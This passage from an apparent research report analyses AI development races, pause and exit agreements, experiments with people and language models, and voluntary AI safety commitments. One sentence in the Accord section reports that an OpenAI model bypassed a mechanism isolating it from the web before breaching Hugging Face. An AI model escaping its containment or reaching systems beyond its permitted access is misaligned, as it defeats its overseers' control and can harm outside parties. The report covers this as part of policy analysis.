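This milder response also works at 0.9, and it sustains permanent pacing under the same condition as the grim trigger. So when firms see each other's progress immediately, threatening to leave for good is no more effective than threatening to match the offender and then come back. The threat to leave is also far more dangerous if a firm has to carry it out. Suppose one firm speeds up, the other matches it, and they race for 0.05 time units before pausing for another 0.05 while safety catches up. At a hazard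 of 0.9, the whole episode carries a disaster risk of about 9%, whereas a permanent race at a constant hazard is certain to end in disaster.

The credibility of such threats also matters between countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development and may restart if they catch the other advancing in secret. In an illustrative example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A country that discovers a breach in time therefore restarts, since 1.0 is better than 0.6, even though restarting raises the assumed probability of catastrophe from 20% to 40%.

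Under Gan's condition, a country restarts development only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk. In the example, control over the technology is worth 4 and survival, apart from control, is worth 1. If survival were worth 3 or more, the country would not restart. So a government that cares a great deal about avoiding catastrophe may be a reliable partner in a pause, but its threat to end the pause is hard to believe.

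### The distance beyond which firms stop waiting

The pacing strategy also contains a risk trigger, which works against restraint. Firms that are level with each other but above the threshold pause only if they are close to it. If they are further above it, they race and never stop.

Pausing at a distance D above the threshold means waiting D/g for safety to catch up. Profits do not grow during the wait, and the hazard continues, because the capabilities that created it still exist. At a hazard of 0.9, waiting for a time T and then pacing forever is worth

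0.256 + 0.144e^(−3.9T),

where 3.9 is the discount rate plus the hazard. Racing is worth 0.345 at any distance above the threshold, because the hazard is the same everywhere above it. The two values meet at T = 0.124, which is a distance of 0.062.

The model's time unit is arbitrary. If firms discount profits at 30% a year, one unit is ten years and a hazard of 0.9 is 9% a year:

| Distance above the threshold | Wait for safety to catch up | Chance of disaster during the wait | Value of waiting | What level firms do |
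|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0.400 | Pace |
| 0.03 | 7 months | 5% | 0.370 | Pause, then pace |
| 0.062 | 15 months | 11% | 0.345 | Either |
| 0.10 | 2 years | 16% | 0.322 | Race forever |
| 0.30 | 6 years | 42% | 0.270 | Race forever |

At a distance of 0.10, waiting would give the firms an 84% chance of reaching a permanently safe path. They race instead, which raises their expected profits by 7% but makes an eventual disaster certain. They choose this because they discount the future heavily and ignore the disaster's harm to others. Restraint therefore ends when safety work is furthest behind, which is when outsiders would most want it to continue.

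A single owner of both firms, moving them at the same speed to maximise profit, would choose the same cutoff, so distrust between the firms does not explain it. Better monitoring or harsher penalties for breaches would therefore not lead the firms to choose to wait longer. Someone would have to change the firms' payoffs from waiting and racing, or take the choice away from them.

A higher hazard raises the cutoff only up to a point. With the other numbers unchanged, the cutoff is 0 at a hazard of 0.5, 0.062 at 0.9 and 0.093 at 1.2. It peaks at about 0.171 when the hazard is close to 4.7, then shrinks because waiting itself becomes so dangerous. Whatever the hazard, these firms would wait no more than about 0.34 time units, or three and a half years on the conversion above. The cutoff also applies in the region where pacing is the only one of the two strategies that survives. At a hazard of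 1.2, level firms 0.10 above the threshold still race forever.

Firms that start on the threshold and pace never reach the cutoff. The model has no surprises, and everyone always knows where the threshold is. Real developers could discover that their safety methods work less well than they thought, which would suddenly put them far above the threshold even if no one broke a rule. They may also be above it when they first try to reach an agreement.

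The cutoff also limits how long a penalty can last. If two firms start at the threshold and race for 0.124 time units, they end up 0.062 above it. They are then only just willing to pause, and the race and the pause together carry a disaster risk of about 20%. After a longer race they would not pause at all, so a penalty the firms intended as temporary can become permanent.

### Breaches that come to light too late

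The analysis so far assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh extend the analysis by keeping each new capability hidden for a fixed lag L, after which it becomes public and begins to generate both profit and risk.

A firm that secretly goes to full speed gains on its pacing rival for the whole of the lag. When the rival finds out, it races as well, but both firms now move at speed 1 and the gap never closes. The offender keeps a lead of L(1 − g) until disaster strikes. With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

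0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, breaking the agreement is worth 0.345 to the offender, the same as an ordinary joint race. This value reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at a lag of L = 0.61. At that point the offender's lead is about 0.30, and its profit is 36% higher than if it were level with its rival. If progress stays hidden any longer, the threat of a race no longer deters developers from breaking the agreement.

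If one time unit is ten years, 0.61 units is about six years, much longer than a company could plausibly keep a new model secret. But the permissible lag depends heavily on the hazard, and at a hazard of 0.6 it is only 0.088 units, or ten and a half months. At a hazard of 1 or above, firms pace no matter how long the lag is, because a firm does worse by racing even if its rival never catches it. Secrecy is therefore most damaging where pacing is only slightly better than racing.

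In this model, hidden capabilities have no effect until the firm deploys them, but an unreleased AI system can help its developer build the next one and can cause harm inside the company. If secret progress speeds up further progress, the offender's lead grows faster and the permissible lag is probably shorter.

A threat to leave that works when an agreement is signed can weaken later. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it secretly breaks a pause at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capabilities. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it needs only 8.6 months if it waits a year before breaking the pause, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The leader has to discover the breach and restart development within that time.

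The leader can deter a breach without catching every attempt. With the payoffs above, a country receives 3.2 if it gets away with a breach, 1.0 if it is caught in time, and 2.5 if it complies. A 32% chance of being caught in time therefore makes a breach no better than complying. To keep that chance at 32% while the window shrinks from 12 months to 5.7, monitoring must produce discoveries about twice as often, at 0.067 a month instead of 0.032. In Gan's example, each country is willing to fund at most 0.056 a month, so the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months, even though both countries have complied and neither has changed its aims. The payoffs and monitoring costs are assumptions, so the date is not a reliable estimate. The finding that deterrence gets harder over time seems more reliable, provided that computing power keeps growing during the pause.

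Developers need to see each other's restraint as well as breaches. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that race until they stop and cannot restart. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when both have stopped. If one firm stops first, its rival learns of it after a random delay. Until then, the first firm loses ground while the danger continues. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 time units.

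Faster news can also make matters worse before it makes them better. In a further example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is ever willing to stop. If the average delay before a firm learns that the other has stopped is more than about 2.3 time units, the two can still stop together at an agreed moment. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because news is fast enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too slow for either to risk stopping first. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below 0.56. A modest improvement in transparency between developers that deeply distrust each other could therefore remove their only way of stopping.

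### False alarms

A breach trigger also requires evidence of what each developer did, and that evidence may be poor. Economists have studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

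The firms choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. Overproducing increases a firm's profit today but also raises the chance that the price will fall below the trigger. The firms set their output so that these two effects balance exactly, so nobody cheats. The cartel still breaks down at times because weak demand can also push the price below the trigger.

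When the price falls, each firm can work out that the others have complied and that demand is to blame, yet they carry out the punishment anyway. If low prices went unpunished, no firm would have a reason to hold back its output in future. And once the others have returned to competition, each firm does best by competing too. Green and Porter showed that repeated price wars can help hold a working cartel together, whereas economists had tended to read them as a sign that a cartel was failing.

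Their example uses weekly prices and figures close to Porter's estimates for American railway freight in the 1880s. In any normal week, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a breakdown lasting ten weeks. The cartel therefore breaks down roughly once a year and spends a fifth of the time in breakdown.

A cartel can tolerate this, because its members lose some profit for ten weeks and then start earning again. A safety regime that worked the same way would expose everyone to a risk of disaster each time. If we combine the two models and assume a hazard of 9% a year above the safety threshold, firms that race for ten weeks from the threshold must then pause for another ten before safety catches up. Each false alarm therefore brings 20 weeks of danger and a disaster risk of about 3.4%. The cumulative risk is 29% after ten false alarms and 50% after twenty, even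 though no firm has ever broken the rules.

A permanent race is much more dangerous than a temporary breakdown. Suppose a false alarm occurs once in 20 years on average. If each one starts a ten-week breakdown, the chance of disaster over 20 years is about 3%. If the first one starts a race that never ends, the chance is 38%, and disaster is certain over a long enough period. The firms might still accept such an agreement, because at this rate of false alarms the agreement is worth about 0.39 to each of them, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. Their willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is safe for everyone else.

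However, a brief penalty may be too weak. A cartel member that overproduces for a week gains a week's extra profit, which ten weeks of competition can cancel. A developer that races in secret gains a lead that remains when the others go back to pacing. To deter secret racing, the penalty would have to remove that lead, for example by requiring the offender to pause while the others catch up. The members would then have to agree on who the offender was, whereas Green and Porter's firms cannot single anyone out and have to punish the whole industry.

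People may also be less forgiving than the theory assumes. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested this theory and a related one experimentally. Both theories assume that price wars are temporary, but permanent price wars described participants' behaviour better. If developers reacted the same way, an agreement designed around short breakdowns might not recover from the first one.

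### More firms, safety work and formal membership

With two firms, the race that punishes a breach harms the offender and the firm that chose to start it. A third firm would suffer from a race it had neither provoked nor started, and would have little choice about joining in. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the most advanced firm, so once one firm is racing, the others' restraint makes nobody safer. Any one firm can therefore remove the agreement's safety benefit by racing, which makes the threat of leaving very strong. If each firm's conduct adds separately to the danger, as in Gan's contest, the remaining members can still reduce the risk by staying, so they have a reason not to carry out the threat.

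In the model, safety progresses at a fixed rate that firms cannot affect. Real developers do much of the safety research themselves, and a race may draw staff and computing power away from it, which would make a penalty race more dangerous than the figures above indicate. A pause could speed up safety research. If safety progressed at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs between the regions would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6. Pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.4, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at 0.9. The distance at which level firms give up waiting would about double, from 0.062 to 0.126. Firms that could count on faster safety work during a pause would therefore have more reason to start one and complete it.

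The model has no formal membership, so a developer leaves the agreement only by changing its speed. One that formally withdrew but kept pacing would trigger no penalty, while one that stayed a member and raced would trigger it as soon as the others found out. A real regime can treat open exit and secret breach differently, and it might want to because a developer can sometimes gain more from secret breach. At a hazard of 0.9, a developer that complies can expect 0.400. One that announces its departure and races can expect only 0.345, because its rival responds at once. One that remains a member and hides its progress for one time unit can expect 0.410, so a developer that wants to race and can keep it secret has no reason to use a right to leave openly.

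## What people and AI agents do when they can leave or race

In theory, a threat to leave works because everyone can calculate what they would lose if it were carried out. Real people may leave in anger, remain out of habit or misjudge what their partners will do. Experiments can show how much this behaviour matters, although the players are students, online volunteers or language models rather than AI companies.

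### Leaving as a threat

*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) describes the one-round experiment mentioned earlier, in which the freedom not to take part helped only as a threat. Students in Nottingham played in pairs, and each had 20 tokens. Each token was worth 3 points to a player who kept it, or 2 points to each player if it was put into a joint account. Players got 80 points each if both put in everything and 60 each if neither put in anything.

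In one treatment, 68 students had to take part, and they contributed 22% of their tokens on average. Another 68 could see their partner's contribution and then cancel the project, which gave both players 61 points. This group contributed 47%. When people could instead decide beforehand whether to enter the game, the average stayed at 22%, even when the reward for staying out rose from 61 points to 70.

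The threat of exit can therefore deter free-riding. Here it more than doubled what people offered to pay, but it can hardly have raised what they earned, because somebody cancelled in 76% of pairs. Even if all the remaining pairs had earned the full 80 points each, the average would have been about 65, compared with about 64 for the students who had to take part. In a safety regime, an offer would likewise protect nobody if somebody later cancelled it.

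Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons asked in 1984 whether cooperators leave more readily than defectors. If they do, a regime loses its contributors first and keeps its free riders. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, cite their work for a more hopeful view, in which people who distrust others leave and cooperative people stay. Nosenzo and Tufano used a separate game to measure students' tendency to return cooperation, and found that it did not predict who cancelled. Cancelling depended instead on how the partner had behaved. Students who had paid more than their partner cancelled in 80% of cases, while those who had paid the same or less went ahead in 90%. With only 68 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of character. Still, it suggests that members who were complying are the most likely to leave over a breach, whatever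 their general disposition.

Cancelling worked as a punishment because it also took the joint project away from the free rider. Nosenzo and Tufano note that this cannot happen with goods that nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as clean air. Protection from an AI catastrophe is also such a good. They also summarise an experiment by Ehrhart and Keser (1999) in which people who could move to other groups or start new ones contributed more than theory predicts for self-interested players. This experiment is a human version of the migration model and has the same limit for AI.

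### Leaving after a failure

Gaudeul and colleagues come closer to an exit triggered by risk, because their participants saw only whether a project had failed. They studied 316 people in Jena, almost all of them students, over 32 periods with three successive partners. In each period, both partners chose between a joint project and a project of their own, learned what the other had chosen, and then picked an effort level from 0 to 10. The joint project succeeded with probability

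√(total effort / 22).

If both partners put in 5, they succeeded 67% of the time, while one person putting in 5 alone would succeed 48% of the time. Success paid each partner 20 units in half of the treatments, and paid one partner 24 and the other 16 in the rest. Partners bore the full cost of their effort whether or not they succeeded. They never learned how hard the other had worked, so they couldn't tell whether a failure came from low effort or bad luck. Anyone who left could come back in the next period.

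The treatments differed in how well people could do alone:

| What leaving offered | Periods with both in the joint project | Periods together that ended in an exit | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving not allowed | 100% | None | 7.9 |
| No chance of success | 98% | 1% | 7.9 |
| A solo project | 87% | 3% | 7.4 |
| A solo project with 2 free units of effort | 63% | 5% | 7.1 |
| A solo project with 4 free units of effort | 30% | 10% | 7.2 |

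When both partners stayed, they earned about 8 units each in every treatment. An easier exit therefore did not make people work harder together or slack off more. It mainly broke up pairs, many of which would have done better by staying together. (Some exits in the last row made sense, since a person who chose the best effort alone could expect about 8.5 units when payoffs were equal. In practice, people working alone there averaged 7.4.)

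Many people left because they wrongly expected their partner to leave. When they left, they underestimated the chance that their partner would stay by 20 to 29 percentage points. In the three treatments with a working solo project, 158 of the 178 exits came from people who thought their partner was working hard enough to make staying worthwhile, provided that the partner stayed too. A cascade of departures may therefore happen without any rise in risk, if each developer believes that the others are about to leave.

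People were also about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to stay after a success than after a failure, even allowing for what the result implied about their partner's effort. Gaudeul and colleagues think that when leaving was expensive, people left mainly to punish failure. The punishment didn't work, since partners who had been left alone put in no more effort once the other person returned. The threat of leaving did change behaviour in Nottingham, and one likely reason is that students there could see exactly what their partner had paid. This fits the earlier comparison, in which a breach trigger deterred cheating much better than a risk trigger.

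In Jena, people who left escaped the joint project completely, so k was 0. Their leaving also made the project more likely to fail, because it lost their effort. People who stayed on alone earned about 4 units or less. But the leavers did nothing further to endanger their old partners.

### Refusing to join

McEvoy's experiment in *Not It* is a better model of who signs an agreement because outsiders share in the benefits. Students in groups of ten had 60 seconds to join or refuse, and each could see the others' decisions as they came in. Everyone started with 8 experimental dollars. If enough people joined, each member paid a fixed cost, and everyone in the group, member or not, received 3 dollars for every member. If too few joined, everyone kept their 8 dollars. In each version, 40 students played 13 rounds.

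| | Low cost (7 dollars) | High cost (15.08 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed | 3 | 6 |
| Payoff of a member if exactly enough join | 10 | 10.92 |
| Payoff of a non-member in that case | 17 | 26 |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 96% | 62% |
| Agreements with exactly the minimum number | 30% | 88% |

In theory, the first people to decide should refuse, which leaves the rest with no choice but to join. At the low cost, most of the early decisions were to join instead, while at the high cost, most of the first four decisions were refusals.

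That made each of the remaining six pivotal. In 38% of rounds at least one of them refused. If the other five would have joined, the person who refused gave up 2.92 experimental dollars, or 29 US cents, and cost each of the four outsiders $1.80. The refusals may have been spiteful, or six people may be harder to coordinate than three. McEvoy could not tell which, because the number of members needed and the reward for staying out rose together. Nosenzo and Tufano cite experiments by Cason, Saijo and others in which spite did play a part. People who had joined contributed less than was in their own interest, to hurt those who had opted out but would still benefit.

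A company with billions at stake has more to lose from that kind of spite than a student with 29 cents at stake. But a company also has a better reason to resent free riders, because a rival that saves money on safety can use it to take customers. A pivotal member is therefore less certain to comply than the payoffs alone would imply, at least when others are visibly profiting from its compliance. The experiment did not test whether members would leave later, since those who joined could not withdraw and the software made them pay.

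### Private protection and a gamble for everyone

Participants in Gross and De Dreu's experiment could buy their way out of a shared disaster, and often did so even when a common solution was cheaper. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), nobody could escape alone, and a risky alternative made people cooperate more.

Groups of four had 200 tokens between them and were certain to lose whatever they did not protect. Each token a member paid into a group account protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens removed the threat. In one version this was the only defence. In the other, a group that fell short could use a technical fix that represented solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight away from Earth to cool it). Any single member could deploy it at no cost. If it worked, everyone kept all their remaining tokens, and if it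 failed, they lost them all. The 104 participants played 12 rounds in changing groups, with either equal or unequal endowments.

| Chance that the fix works | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Members who deployed the fix after a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| No fix available | 8% | None |
| 90% | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 39% | 7% |

Groups reached the target in 29% of rounds overall when the fix was available, up from 8%, even though self-interested players who don't mind risk should contribute the same or less in that case. Cherry and colleagues suggest that people feared a "rogue" member would gamble with everyone's money. They had reason to fear this, because if each of four members independently has a 7% chance of deploying a fix that fails nine times in ten, there is a 25% chance that at least one will deploy it.

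This is the most encouraging result here for a regime whose members cannot escape the effects of one another's actions. When a shortfall lets one reckless member endanger everybody, the others may work harder to avoid it. But in the experiment, nobody could gamble once the group reached its target, whereas a developer can leave a regime that is meeting its target. The person who deployed the fix also gained nothing that the others didn't, so the experiment had no equivalent of a commercial prize. Groups with the fix available still fell short in 71% of rounds.

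### People in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced for a prize. The 340 people who completed it were recruited online, and each played a company racing one competitor. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

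Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings, while losers faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and found no difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble did not predict their choices.

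The size of the prize may explain why the risk level mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the competitor always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player's risk of a setback is only 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99 points. When the maximum is 60%, the expected payoff is about 103 points. A little unsafe development therefore raises the expected payoff a lot at every risk level, provided that the competitor doesn't respond.

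The result in the title comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned. They estimated how a player's position affected the next choice, and the answer depended on what both players had just done:

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player is behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 34% higher |
| Player Safe, competitor Unsafe | 8% higher |
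| Player Unsafe, competitor Safe | 16% lower |
| Both Unsafe | 19% lower |

Only the first row clearly supports the title. By its estimate, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57% of the time. To fall a full step behind, a player has to play Safe in two rounds while the competitor plays Unsafe. The estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test (p-value 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first choices (p-value 0.113).

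The competitor's last move seems to matter more, but how much depends on the analysis. In a simpler version, seeing the competitor choose Unsafe would raise the same person's probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 70%. But some pairs are more reckless from the start, which makes partners look as if they are copying each other. In another analysis that allowed for this, the effect of the competitor's move was less than half the comparable estimate and no longer statistically significant.

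There is some support for the idea that developers race because others do, and weaker support for the idea that they race because they are losing. The experiment cannot show how people respond to the risk of a shared catastrophe, because a setback harmed only the winner, so a player who expected to lose had nothing to fear from Unsafe development. The experiment also included no safety agreement to join or leave.

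### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human 56%, but its mix of choice sequences did not resemble the human one. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did.

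Two of the models also raced in groups of three to five, for 180 races. The share of Unsafe choices did not consistently rise or fall as competitors were added. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of more competition.

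Position mattered for one model but depended on the prompt. Some agents received a description of their company's executive as cautious or as fond of risk:

| Model and description of the executive | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% Unsafe | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, fond of risk | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 86% |

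The first row looks like fear of falling behind, and the second looks like the reverse. Pham and colleagues point out that agents that often choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to become the leaders, which could produce the second pattern even if an agent's position had no influence on its choices. The human data have the same problem.

Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that received the full range. Human players' own taste for risk made almost no difference to their choices. The agents' choices depended heavily on the instructions, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave.

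It is also unclear how well the agents understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

### Language models facing a shared disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues had five models play 3,950 games under the rules of the 2008 experiment. In one set of games, six copies of the same model played together at 11 levels of risk, from zero to certain disaster.

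| Model | Average paid at zero risk, out of 40 | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% |

Human groups in 2008 did far better when the risk was high. By contrast, four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Strong risk aversion might explain this, but it can't explain why four of the five also paid at zero risk, where paying only loses money.

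When prompted that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, but both still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%. With this prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its payments to the size of the risk, paying about 8 units at 10% and 20 units at 90%. In separate questions, three of the models usually identified which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they kept paying the same amount.

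An exit trigger based on risk would help such agents little, since they barely respond to risk when they are free to stop paying. In another set of games, one model played with five scripted partners who never paid, so the group was bound to miss its target. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid 12 and 11 more units after the target was out of reach, while Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped or nearly stopped paying by then.

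A regime that leaves no margin can fail because of one member's late mistake, as happened in games with mixed groups of models. Gemini nearly always contributed 2 units per round, exactly its fair share over the game, and groups made up only of Gemini never missed the target. When Qwen replaced one of the six Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of models that contributed more than their share could absorb this shortfall.

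Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents that copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six that always played together at a 90% risk, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed the least. In that case, 47% of groups were expected to reach the target, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. When 30 agents met in random groups of six, copying favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The switch to Gemini came once the population reached seven or eight. This supports the earlier doubt about applying the migration model to frontier developers, who would all belong to one group.

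### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments combines a shared disaster, a right to leave and leavers who make the disaster more likely while remaining exposed to it:

| Experiment | Who suffers the disaster | Can players leave? | How one player can harm the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nosenzo and Tufano | No disaster | Yes | By ending the project for both |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Those in the failed project | Yes | By withdrawing effort |
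| McEvoy | No disaster, but a shared benefit | Only before joining | By refusing to contribute |
| Gross and De Dreu | Those without private protection | Yes, by buying protection | By not paying into the fund |
| Cherry and colleagues | Everyone | No | By gambling with everyone's tokens |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Only a winner | No | By winning the prize |
| Huynh and colleagues | Everyone | No | By not contributing |

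The game of 2008, with €40 for each of six people and a target of €120, would need only a few changes. The failure probability p would be 0.7. At the start of any round, a player could openly leave and stop paying, while the target stayed at €120. Besides a version without exit, four treatments would each change one thing. The table gives what the first person to leave could expect to end up with, if they went before the first round:

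| Treatment | If the other five pay the full €120 | If the other five give up |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs €5 and gives full escape (k = 0) | €35 | €35 |
| Leaving costs €5 and gives no escape (k = 1) | €35 | €7 |
| As above, and each leaver adds 0.1 to the risk, even if the group reaches the target | €31 | €3 |
| As above, but leaving brings a gain of €5 | €41 | €13 |

A player who stays while everyone pays a fair share keeps €20. With full escape, leaving is better whatever the others do. In the other three treatments, leaving is better only if the remaining five cover the leaver's €20. They would each have to pay €24, which in the second treatment would leave them with €16, compared with the €12 they could expect if nobody paid. If players care only about money, the five should cover the leaver's share, and someone who expects this should leave. But McEvoy's students often refused to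 cover for others, and a group known to refuse might keep all its members.

The second and third treatments would show whether people respond to dangerous leavers by contributing more, as they did to the risky climate fix, or by leaving too, as the pessimists in Jena did. The last treatment would add the commercial motive. All of them should count disasters as well as earnings, because an exit option can improve one and worsen the other. Further versions could let people leave in secret, or let the target shrink when someone leaves.

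Ten groups per treatment, the number used in 2008, would be too few. The experimenters would need about 90 groups per treatment, or 2,700 people across all five treatments, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 30%.

Even a study of that size would be better evidence of an effect's direction than of how large it would be in industry. Participants in the existing experiments were mostly anonymous, could not talk to each other and earned roughly the price of a meal. Developers negotiate, know their rivals by name, answer to boards and investors, and will meet again for years. These differences may make developers less likely to leave because of a misunderstanding and more likely to leave for profit. Teams of managers who could negotiate and had to agree among themselves before each choice would make better participants than individual students. Language models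 would be cheaper than either, but their choices would be good evidence only about companies that let such models decide.

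## What current AI safety commitments say about leaving

Real AI safety commitments are looser than the agreements in any of these experiments. Developers join most of them voluntarily, and no software enforces them. The form an exit would take depends on who made the commitment, what it covers, what conditions release the developer from it, what the developer would lose by leaving, and whether anyone else would notice.

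### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet regularly to update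 their standards.

The Accord's published text has no withdrawal clause, no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects that it will not slow the race. It also has no end date, whereas the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The Accord's 2026 signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

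A company could therefore leave the Accord by announcing its departure. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The main deterrent to leaving would probably be the displeasure of an administration that awards federal contracts and decides which chips Nvidia may export.

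In December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Meet minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have independent board members review its compliance |

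The auditors have no date by which they must finish, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

The Accord also seems easy to follow. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices. Suppose that complying lowers a company's payoff by 1 and that leaving would lower it by 5 through lost goodwill. If the company cannot escape the shared risk, it does worse by leaving at every level of risk, whether or not the others depend on its contribution. The Accord could last for years for this reason alone, so its survival would be little evidence of whether a stricter agreement would hold. It is also unclear whether the existing practices are enough. Deutscher points out that an OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web before it breached Hugging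 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A company that quietly did less than it promised might go unnoticed for a long time, whereas an open exit would make headlines. The company's auditor reports to its own board, and the published wording doesn't require anyone to release the findings. The regular meetings may help the signatories monitor each other, though a company can attend without revealing much. Outsiders know even less about a separate voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the framework, which annoyed smaller labs.

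The terms may still change. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for recommending how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas, including the control and accountability of models.

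### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The companies' own safety policies give more detail about when a promise lapses. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for more restraint as danger rose. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each would require. If capabilities outran the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted by PC Gamer.

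Over the next two and a half years, the leading developers added conditions about one another:

| Date | Developer | What others do | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, advances so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions as an emergency response |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
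| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own |
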